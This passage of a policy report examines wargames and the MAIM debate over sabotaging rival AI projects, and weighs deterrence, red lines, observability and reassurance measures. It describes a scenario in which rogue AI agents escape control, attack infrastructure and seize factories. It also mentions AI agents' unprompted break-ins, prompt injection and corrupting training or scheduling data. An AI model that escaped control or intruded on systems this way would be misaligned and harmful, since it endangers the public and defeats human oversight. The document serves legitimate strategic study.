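In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, the players at first don't know who has attacked them. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions, beginning in spring 2025. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started to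 take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

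The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure against attack and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Fear of another attack made the players favour a more aggressive response and more preventive action. Such fear can also reduce the amount of evidence a government requires before it acts. Suppose that cooperating with China would do the United States 30 units of harm if China were guilty, while mobilising against China would do it 70 units of harm if China were innocent. Mobilising is then the better choice only if the chance that China is guilty exceeds 70%. If the risk of further attacks raises the harm from cooperating with a guilty China from 30 to 70,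 the threshold falls to 50%, and the government could mobilise on evidence that would previously have been too weak.

Alder's government could face the same problem if a training run failed. It would probably have less help than RAND's players, who learned after only a week who was responsible.

Once the players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, all four groups looked for ways to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The players were targeting the AI, but a rival might struggle to tell such an attack from sabotage of its own project. If the AI were running in one of Birch's data centres, an American attack on it could destroy the same chips as a preventive strike would. A warning beforehand would help, and all four groups wanted the United States to set up a back channel with China before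 any such crisis.

The players also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the confusion, so they asked for ways to deter that. They might therefore have had to threaten China and ask for its help in the same week.

RAND chose to focus the exercise on the loss of control over AI, and the second turn gave the United States and China a common enemy. In a contest over an AI lead, each government might worry mainly about the other, so the exercise isn't evidence that governments would usually choose cooperation.

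### An AI agent in the role of Beijing

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes in *Red Kraken* an exercise it ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. The agent's developers had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

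The game takes place in summer 2027. A Chinese military exercise has effectively cut off Taiwan, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to send forces there. Each side divides a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five are traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involve newer weaknesses, many of them in AI systems. One of these is prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions (Defense One, 2026). A side wins a target if it has at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

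These rules favour an attacker that can concentrate its effort. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. The attacker then needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four and ignore the other six. If the defender instead put ten tokens on each of two targets, an attacker that knew this could attack six of the others with three tokens each.

The game had three moves:

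1. The American team spread its tokens widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the companies that provide information technology to shippers.
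3. The Americans still had to defend many targets. Red Kraken attacked AI-enabled logistics software that they had left undefended, and tried to corrupt the data used to schedule cargo.

This game was about a conflict over Taiwan, not an AI lead. Beijing could attack AI systems that helped to move American forces, but none of the ten targets was an American AI laboratory. Beijing also needed a much shorter delay than a country trying to catch up in AI would. Three days can matter to an army trying to reach a port before an invasion, but they are only about 1.5% of a 6.5-month AI lead.

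Red Kraken's third move is still relevant to AI projects because it resembles covertly corrupting a training run. The game also illustrates why protecting data centres alone may not be enough. Once the American team had defended the obvious sites, the attacker turned to their suppliers.

CSIS considers the agent effective at imitating Beijing, but the exercise couldn't compare the agent's choices with those of Chinese leaders. An agent trained on China's past operations may predict similar ones well. But a preventive attack on a frontier AI project has no publicly known precedent, so the agent would have to extrapolate from operations with other aims.

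In Defense One's account of the exercise, Representative Michael McCaul said that China was "three to five months behind us", which he considered a short time. Most measurements given earlier fall between four and seven months. Leaders who underestimate a lead may feel more pressure to act before it disappears.

### Why players' choices are not forecasts

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises can show which options occur to experienced people, what they find confusing and what they would want to know before acting. It is much harder to learn from them how likely a government is to attack.

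The people who design an exercise influence what the players choose. In RAND's sessions, players discuss courses of action their fictional staffs propose. If these include a cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory, players will probably discuss it even if none of them would have thought of it. Otherwise, they may run out of time before anyone raises it. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its suggested responses between sessions, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same choices.

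The players may differ from the people who would make the decision in a real crisis. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former American government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience. RAND also looked for officials who worked on AI or were interested in it. They may take a claim of AGI more seriously than an official who regards it as science fiction.

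Two other sets of exercises involved more officials but did not focus on whether to attack a rival that was about to pull ahead in AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten sessions of Viral Uplift, a RAND scenario in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

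Chance can also heavily affect the results of a small number of sessions. Players discuss the crisis together and influence one another, so six sessions provide six group decisions, however many people take part. If each group had a 39% chance of recommending an attack, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the six would recommend one. Six sessions without such a recommendation would therefore rule out only fairly high rates, and only for similar groups facing the same scenario.

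Even an accurate rate would be only one factor in the probability of an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a crisis like the one in the exercise will occur, a 30% chance that the president's advisers would then recommend an attack, and a 50% chance that the president would accept their advice. The overall probability is 1.5% (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5). An exercise of this kind provides evidence only about the 30%.

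RAND's sessions end when the players make their recommendation to the president, so nobody has to give the order or deal with the consequences. The president's decision could matter a great deal. An exercise about Kahuta that stopped at the same point would have left out Indira Gandhi's decision to call off the raid.

Exercises could provide stronger evidence if researchers compared different versions of the same crisis. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players of Robot Insurgency might be able to identify the attacker quickly. Suppose 14 of 20 groups recommended mobilising against China without this ability, and only six of 20 did so with it. Neither share would be a reliable forecast, but if RAND assigned the groups at random, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. It would suggest that identifying the attacker quickly makes a rushed attack less likely.

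Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns across 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, which facilitators had run over four years. They saw AI races repeatedly destabilise the simulated world and thought international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. A pattern that recurs with many different players is more persuasive than a single session, but it may still come partly from the game's rules. These conclusions also depend on what the facilitators noticed.

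In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of AGI. Such an exercise could expose disagreements and bad assumptions before a real crisis, especially if some participants played the Chinese side. But the Chinese government might hear about it and conclude that the United States was planning an attack. Secrecy could add to that suspicion, so the organisers would have to decide how much to tell the Chinese government.

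## The case for and against deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government with a plan to stop a rival's AI project could announce it in advance and hope that the threat alone would deter the rival. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would turn such threats into a lasting arrangement between states. Researchers at several institutes criticised the proposal, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

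### What the proposal claims

MAIM is partly descriptive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can already spy on and disable each other's frontier projects, and that no superpower would tolerate a rival racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of such a system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore act to stop the project before it was finished, and a government that knew this would hesitate to start one.

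MAIM is both a description and a recommendation, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it more orderly. Someone could accept the description but reject the recommendation. For example, they might agree that China would sabotage an American project but think the United States should prepare to resist.

The threatened actions form the ladder described earlier, which runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The target can back down at each step, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

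Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable:

- States tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival would take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

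### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return, but deterrence by sabotage works differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state a decisive advantage |
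| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the other side needs | Weapons that survive the attack | A way to reach and damage the project |
| What happens if the threat fails to deter | Retaliation can't undo the attack | Sabotage may still stop the project |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's preventive action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to work for most of a century.

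They therefore object to critics who test MAIM against the conditions for nuclear deterrence. Mazarr's criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* still applies despite this objection. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other's weapons would survive, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first and succeed.

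An attack on an AI project would still give the attacker less than a successful nuclear first strike. If Birch's government wrecked Alder's data centre, Alder's government would keep its hackers and missiles, and could wreck Birch's data centre in return. Its ability to retaliate would weaken if Alder's country depended on its most advanced AI to carry out cyberattacks.

### Where the red line lies

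A red line is an act a state has said it won't tolerate. A nuclear launch makes a good one because nobody could mistake it for ordinary activity. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent. A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to AI that helps human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves.

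David Abecassis thinks drawing the line at the start of automated research is too late. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he argues that very little separates acceptable uses of AI, such as writing software, from a system that could produce a weapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. A rival that waited that long would have almost no margin for error.

Drawing the line at training models that could do such research creates other problems. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so the line would cover ordinary commercial products. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training by giving it new tools.

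Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026 shows how slicing could happen without any intention to deceive. People supervised this work, so it was assistance by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition. It is less clear whether they would still call it assistance if AI led 95% of a laboratory's work and a few people approved the results. A company could move gradually from one to the other without obviously crossing a line at any point.

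Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws with imprecise standards such as "reasonable" behaviour. They think a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, but that governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks.

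The examples show that a vague threat can deter. But a vague line is harder to keep when staying well clear of it means giving up revenue. A country can leave its rival's power grid alone for decades and lose nothing, whereas AI companies make money by moving closer to the line every month.

The two sides are closer on the remedy. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with a wider safety margin. But an earlier line also forbids more. A limit on the number of chips at one site, for example, would be fairly easy to check, but it would also restrict companies that wanted the chips to serve customers.

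### Whether a rival could see the line being crossed

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it, a problem Jason Ross Arnold examines in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). States can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on things they can't count, such as better algorithms and learning more from the same data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had achieved so much with relatively little computing power.

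A rival would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that are developing frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although the models they publish reveal something about their progress. China might therefore know more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones, which might make the United States the more nervous of the two.

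Spying to preserve stability can also cause trouble. A spy may learn both how far a rival has got and how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat the spying as theft. A state that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its project look less advanced. If the other side discovers this, it will trust reassuring evidence less in future.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Birch's government thinks there is a 5% chance that Alder has begun fully automated research. Its spies would raise an alarm 90% of the time if Alder had, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. An alarm would increase the probability only to about 32%, because false alarms about harmless work are more common than correct ones. A second alarm from an independent source would increase it to about 81%. But if both sources were reacting to the same large purchase of chips, the second alarm would add almost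 no information.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say the problem comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Intelligence services will spy on rival projects in any case, and frightened governments may attack on bad evidence. MAIM would at least encourage governments to accept inspections.

Abecassis finds this circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but until it has them, it can't tell when to carry out the threat. To get around this, it might have to threaten something it can already identify, such as an ordinary data centre or a target unrelated to AI. That would look more like blackmail than self-defence, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

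Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may find it harder to ignore an ambiguous alarm, since doing nothing would make its promise look empty. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that states attack harmless targets more often when preventive attacks work better. Under MAIM, states are supposed to keep such attacks effective, so the inspections are more necessary than in an ordinary rivalry.

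### Whether the threat gives anyone a reason to stop

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether MAIM would deter anybody. If a rival sabotages a country's project, the country loses about as much as it would by giving the project up, so it may do better to carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to Alder's country, racing for it costs 10, and the only alternative is to stop, which is worth nothing. Racing is then worthwhile if the project has more than a 10% chance of escaping sabotage. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter racing only if sabotage were at least 90% likely to work.

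Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. He reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. He acknowledges that the sample is limited. In the example, if a sabotaged project would still be worth 30, Alder's country would race even if it were certain to be attacked, because 30 is more than the 10 it spends.

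One way to strengthen the threat is to add harm beyond the loss of the project. This turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to move in this direction to be strong enough, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state could make holding back more attractive by directing its threats at especially dangerous methods, above all automated research, and leaving other AI development alone. Alder's country would then choose between a risky project and a slower one that it could keep. The table shows how much this matters if the slower project is worth 40 and successful sabotage makes the risky one worthless.

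| What Alder's country expects | Chance of escaping sabotage at which racing pays |
|---|---|
| It must otherwise stop, and sabotage destroys only the project | Above 10% |
| It must otherwise stop, and sabotage comes with another 50 of harm | Above 40% |
| It can develop AI more slowly, and sabotage destroys only the project | Above 50% |
| It can develop AI more slowly, and sabotage comes with another 50 of harm | Above 67% |

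In this example, leaving the country a safe alternative deters it more than adding a large punishment, and involves no attack on anything except the project. This is a good reply to Rehman and colleagues, but the approach works only if the rival can tell the two kinds of project apart. If Birch's government might sabotage the slower project by mistake, Alder's country has less reason to choose it.

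Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter. A determined racer would have to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research. If it refused inspections and carried on despite milder attacks, other states would know it meant harm and could consider what they call "sober next steps". At that point, though, MAIM would no longer be deterring the project, and the remaining steps are the most dangerous on the ladder.

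### Failed attacks and unknown attackers

A state can't make a convincing threat if it doubts that it can carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear weapons are almost certain to cause devastation, while nobody knows how well sabotage of a frontier AI project would work. The victim could rebuild, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres are hard to hide underground because they are large and hot, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

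The earlier estimates of recovery times partly support both sides. An attack that stopped most of a project's computing for half a year could erase a typical lead, but an attack on one of its many sites might delay it by only a few weeks. It is therefore more credible that sabotage could keep a race close than that it could guarantee nobody finishes.

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the features that make nuclear deterrence work, since a victim has to know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't need attribution. If Alder's government expects somebody to ruin its project, it has a reason to hold back whether or not it ever learns who did it.

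This is correct about the loss of the project, but it conflicts with another part of their case. They want states to use mild attacks to communicate "rising discomfort" and a readiness to go further, but a covert attack that looks like an ordinary technical failure communicates neither. Even if Alder's engineers discover the sabotage, they can't respond to the message unless they know who sent it and what the sender wants.

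Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If Russia attacked and the United States blamed China, the American response could start a crisis between two countries that had both been keeping to the rules.

### Whether there would be time to respond

A rival has to notice automated research, decide what to do and act before the research produces a decisive advantage. Abecassis cites the possibility that the research would produce one within days or weeks, which would make a red line at automated research irrelevant. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if that time turned out to be too short.

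But even several months may not be long. Suppose Birch's spies need two months to discover that Alder has begun, analysts need a month to agree on what it means, ministers need a month to decide what to do, and hackers need two months to get into Alder's systems. The sabotage then starts after six months. If Alder needs a year to gain a decisive advantage, Birch has time to try a mild attack first and see how Alder responds. If Alder needs six months, Birch has time for one attempt at most and will be tempted to skip the lower steps of the escalation ladder. If Alder needs only three months, it will gain the advantage before Birch's ministers have met to decide on a response.

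Birch's government could respond two months sooner by breaking into Alder's systems in advance and leaving malicious software there. But if Alder's engineers found the software, they might think an attack had already begun, and this could cause the crisis that the threat was supposed to prevent.

AI progress can also be too slow for MAIM to apply. Delaney points out in an IAPS essay that if AI improves gradually enough, a rival may be able to keep up, so no one gains a decisive advantage or has much reason to attack. MAIM fits best if automated research takes months to a few years to transform the balance of power.

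That range is plausible but far from certain, and governments would have to design their threats without knowing whether they would get years of warning or hardly any.

### Whether the threat could start a war

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity. Arnold describes how this could lead to an attack. One government fears an attack from a rival that believes the government is close to superintelligence, so it considers attacking first. The rival knows this and therefore has a reason to attack even sooner.

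The victim might also respond to sabotage with something much worse. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that Americans seemingly could not tell a conventional Chinese long-range missile strike on the United States from a nuclear one, so a conventional attack on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war.

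Because of these risks, the United States might be able to deter the sabotage. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance in the future than nuclear war now. Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible at all, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against threatening to destroy a whole AI industry from the air, but a weaker one against threatening to disrupt a few of the largest training sites by cyberattack.

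Hendrycks and Khoja deny that MAIM adds aggression, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that a state threatening to sabotage it is defending itself. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that an unstructured race would be worse, because frightened states would attack anyway, but without agreed steps or a chance to talk.

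Whether both sides agree on who the aggressor is may matter more than who it is. Alder's government would probably regard its project as normal business and an attack on it as an act of war. If Birch's government saw the project as the act of war and its own attack as self-defence, each would feel entitled to respond to the other. An escalation ladder could help, but the two governments would have to agree on it before the crisis.

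The claim that MAIM is better than an unstructured race is more convincing than the claim in the title of Hendrycks and Khoja's article that it is the best option. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation and leaves open whether a race or MAIM would be worse. Neither comparison shows that threats are safer than the approach Mazarr prefers, which relies mainly on restraint and reassurance.

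### Security that keeps out criminals but lets in states

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM requires AI projects to be secure enough to stop terrorists and other criminals from stealing their models, but not so secure that a superpower can't see what is going on inside or interfere with it.

On RAND's five-level scale, this roughly means stopping at the third level, since the fourth should stop some state operations. Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue the fifth level, because stopping short of it would keep cyberattacks effective and give a rival less reason to use missiles.

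The gap between the levels would be hard to maintain. Criminals may acquire tools that once belonged only to states, and a company that strengthens its defences against criminals will also make spying harder for governments. States could also use their access to steal. Someone defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that theft could count as a maiming attack, since it reduces the leader's lead. But it does so by speeding up the follower, so it doesn't reduce the danger that someone will lose control of the technology.

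The leader's government would also have to accept weaker protection for what might be its most valuable technology. Wildeford and Delaney describe the obvious alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not clearly riskier than MAIM would be without well-coordinated red lines.

*Against racing to AGI* considers what happens if security improves anyway. A state-backed project could have much stronger physical and digital defences than today's companies, and could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival could enforce its threats only with missiles. A false report that an opponent was training a dangerous system in a particular building might then lead straight to a strike that risked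 nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja count it as a benefit that a threatened state would have to spend heavily on protection, because this would slow its research. But once that protection was in place, its rival would have lost the mildest ways of stopping that state. Threats that fail to deter could therefore leave the rival with only the most escalatory options.

MAIM may weaken over time even if no project hardens its defences. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer machines to reach a given level of capability, and may eventually surpass today's most capable systems without large data centres. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that deterrence will be temporary. It could still give governments and researchers time to make AI safer and reach agreements, though the hostility it creates might make those agreements impossible.

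### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates how likely each premise of the argument is, assuming the premises before it are true. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, though he thinks similar reasoning would apply to other pairs of countries.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
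| China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Delaney uses "losing nearly all its power" to mean that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He thinks China would see this coming because it follows American AI closely. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, and they couldn't learn from even accurate spying on a project what its results would mean for China.

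He thinks China would have a strong reason to attack if it expected to lose power, since few states would trust a dominant rival to respect their independence. But China might hold back because it fears escalation, hopes to catch up, or sees that missile strikes on civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. He expects the American public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. American leaders might still doubt a threat from China, which has issued many "final warnings" without much consequence.

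Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The other 75% is made up of a 30% chance that China doesn't expect to lose its power, a 28% chance that it does but doesn't mount an effective attack, and a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The last outcome is the most likely to lead to a major war.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his definition of the second premise already implies a six-month delay, so that chance is 42% (0.7 × 0.6) on his estimates. The 25% makes more sense as the chance that the United States gives up developing superintelligence alone after such an attack. A 42% chance of a successful Chinese attack is also much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely, although many such attacks would fall short of war.

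The result changes a good deal if one premise does.

| Assumption | Chance that all three premises hold |
|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 25% |
| The first premise falls from 70% to 30% | 11% |
| The second or third falls from 60% to 30% | 13% |
| The third rises from 60% to 90% | 38% |
| All three are 80% | 51% |

Someone would need to give each premise a probability of about 80% to consider the whole argument more likely than not. This is demanding, but the premises may support one another. Delaney treats them as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

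Suppose the first premise holds, and there is a 60% chance that the American government is the kind that would back down. If China can tell which kind it faces, it might have an 80% chance of attacking a government that would back down and a 30% chance of attacking one that would fight. The overall chance of an attack is still 60%, but attacks now mostly happen when they will work. The chance that all three premises hold rises from 25% to 34% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8), and the chance of an attack on a government that refuses to back down falls from 17% to about 8% (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3).

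If China misread American resolve and attacked mainly when the United States would fight, the numbers would shift in the opposite direction. So how well the two governments understand each other's resolve could matter as much as how likely each is to be resolute.

The calculation also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat alone makes the United States hold back and China never has to attack. The second premise would then be false even though deterrence had succeeded. Delaney recognises that American leaders might decide not to race visibly if they expected to be attacked and then to back down, but his three numbers don't account for this. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely MAIM is to deter anyone.

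A high probability also doesn't make MAIM desirable. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war resulting from sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't stop. People who think uncontrolled superintelligence is the greatest danger may accept some risk of war to get a slowdown, while people who think engineers will probably keep it under control, or who would hate to share the future with China's government, may prefer the race.

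### The argument in 2026

At least two of the three RAND critics continued to look for alternatives in 2026. Early in the year, Mazarr repeated their objections and proposed relying on restraint and resilience. In April, Mueller co-wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive disruption, nearly the opposite of keeping projects vulnerable.

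Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their reply before the main events of 2026, some of which help their case. Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centres, so such strikes now have precedents, although both countries were at war. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research also made automated research seem less distant.

Other events support the critics. The same rise was gradual and involved human supervision, which makes a red line hard to draw. The unprompted break-ins by AI agents also made it harder to blame an intrusion on a rival government.

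Commentators disagree about whether governments accept the logic of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert to them. Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks this way. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If these doubts lowered the probability of Delaney's first premise to 30%, his overall estimate would fall to 11%.

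This calm makes an attack less likely for now, but it also leaves the threat with little power to deter. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. If China's leaders came to see automated research as intolerable, Washington might not realise it until the sabotage happened.

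## Proposals to reassure rivals and reduce the incentive to attack

Assurance matters most when a government thinks that waiting would be worse than war. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan, whose leaders were desperate enough in 1941 to start a disastrous war. He thinks China's leaders might feel much the same if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

Going by Burdette and Demelash's four variables, a leading country could make an attack less tempting by reducing the shift in power that a rival expects, making an attack less likely to work, making the consequences of attacking worse for the rival, or weakening the rival's belief that conflict is coming. A measure reassures a rival only if the rival can tell that the leader has taken it, and the leader has to be willing to accept the measure's disadvantages.

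| Measure | What it should change | Can the rival check it? | Why a leader might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share technology or its benefits | The expected shift in power | Yes, while the benefits keep arriving | It strengthens a competitor |
| Spread out and harden data centres | The chance that an attack works | Partly, from satellite images | It costs money and slows the work |
| Get better at tracing attacks | The cost of attacking | Only if the leader reveals some of its methods | Little reason apart from the expense |
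| Promise not to attack or exploit a lead | The belief that conflict is coming | Only once someone breaks the promise | It rules out some options |
| Admit inspectors | The fear of a hidden breakthrough | Yes, in part | It exposes secrets |

### Mazarr's alternative to MAIM

Mazarr calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Like Fearon, he expects a delay before an AI's ideas have practical effects. In that case, neither country would face a single moment when it was about to lose everything. The greater danger would come from a series of smaller threats, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease, and bombing a rival's data centres would not stop them.

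Mazarr's strategy has four parts:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They cooperate against dangers that both fear, and the United States avoids using new AI abilities to dominate other countries.
- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI projects in China and elsewhere, and improves its ability to trace attacks.
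- **Staying level.** It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls far enough behind to consider something desperate.
- **Resilience.** It hides, disperses and defends its AI sites, and prepares the whole country to cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and treats the promises as a base for further agreements.

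Parts of Mazarr's strategy conflict with one another. He wants the United States to be open about its intentions but also to conceal parts of its AI industry, and China may judge those intentions more by the concealment than by the statements. It is also difficult for both countries to stay level with each other. The United States already leads, so its continued investment doesn't reassure China. If China followed the same advice, it would invest more to catch up, and the result could closely resemble the race that the strategy is meant to calm.

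The strategy also depends on Mazarr's forecast that progress will be gradual. He thinks the strategy would still absorb some of the shock of sudden progress. But a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep in that case, because each government would have only weeks to decide whether the other was about to pull far ahead.

### Making a lead less threatening

A rival has less reason to attack if it thinks it could recover from losing the race to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives one reason to think recovery is possible. He describes competition in AI as five races, in which countries try to develop AGI, use AI throughout their economies, dominate the world market, strengthen their armed forces and avoid a large-scale disaster. In his account, the benefits of reaching AGI first arrive over time, as do losses from accidents and misuse, and the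 long-run winner is the country with the greatest benefits after subtracting its losses.

For example, suppose advanced AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year. Alder's country adopts it first but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, so it keeps 60. Birch's country starts six months later, manages the risks better and loses only 25, so it keeps 75. Two and a half years after Alder's country starts, both have gained 150 in total, and from then on Birch's country is ahead.

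Jackson writes about AI accidents and misuse rather than sabotage, but his argument also bears on the incentive to attack. A government that expects to overtake the leader later has less reason to damage the leader's project now. But this expectation offers limited reassurance if the government fears that automated research could give the leader a decisive advantage within a year, because the benefits of better risk management might come too late.

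The leader could also share some of its gains. Mueller mentions joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. In the earlier worked example, Birch's government preferred to wait if its country expected to get at least 0.25 of the stakes from a later war, so Alder's government wouldn't have to offer equality. But technology that makes Birch's country stronger may also make it better at attacking.

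Mueller advises offering benefits that continue only while the other side behaves well. Access to an AI service fits this better than a copy of the weights, because the owner can switch the service off but can't take back the copy. Birch's government might dislike this arrangement, because if its hospitals and factories came to rely on Alder's system, Alder's government could threaten to cut them off.

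Mueller also suggests that a project the United States shared with its allies but not with China might still alarm China less than a purely American one, if China expected the allies to restrain the United States.

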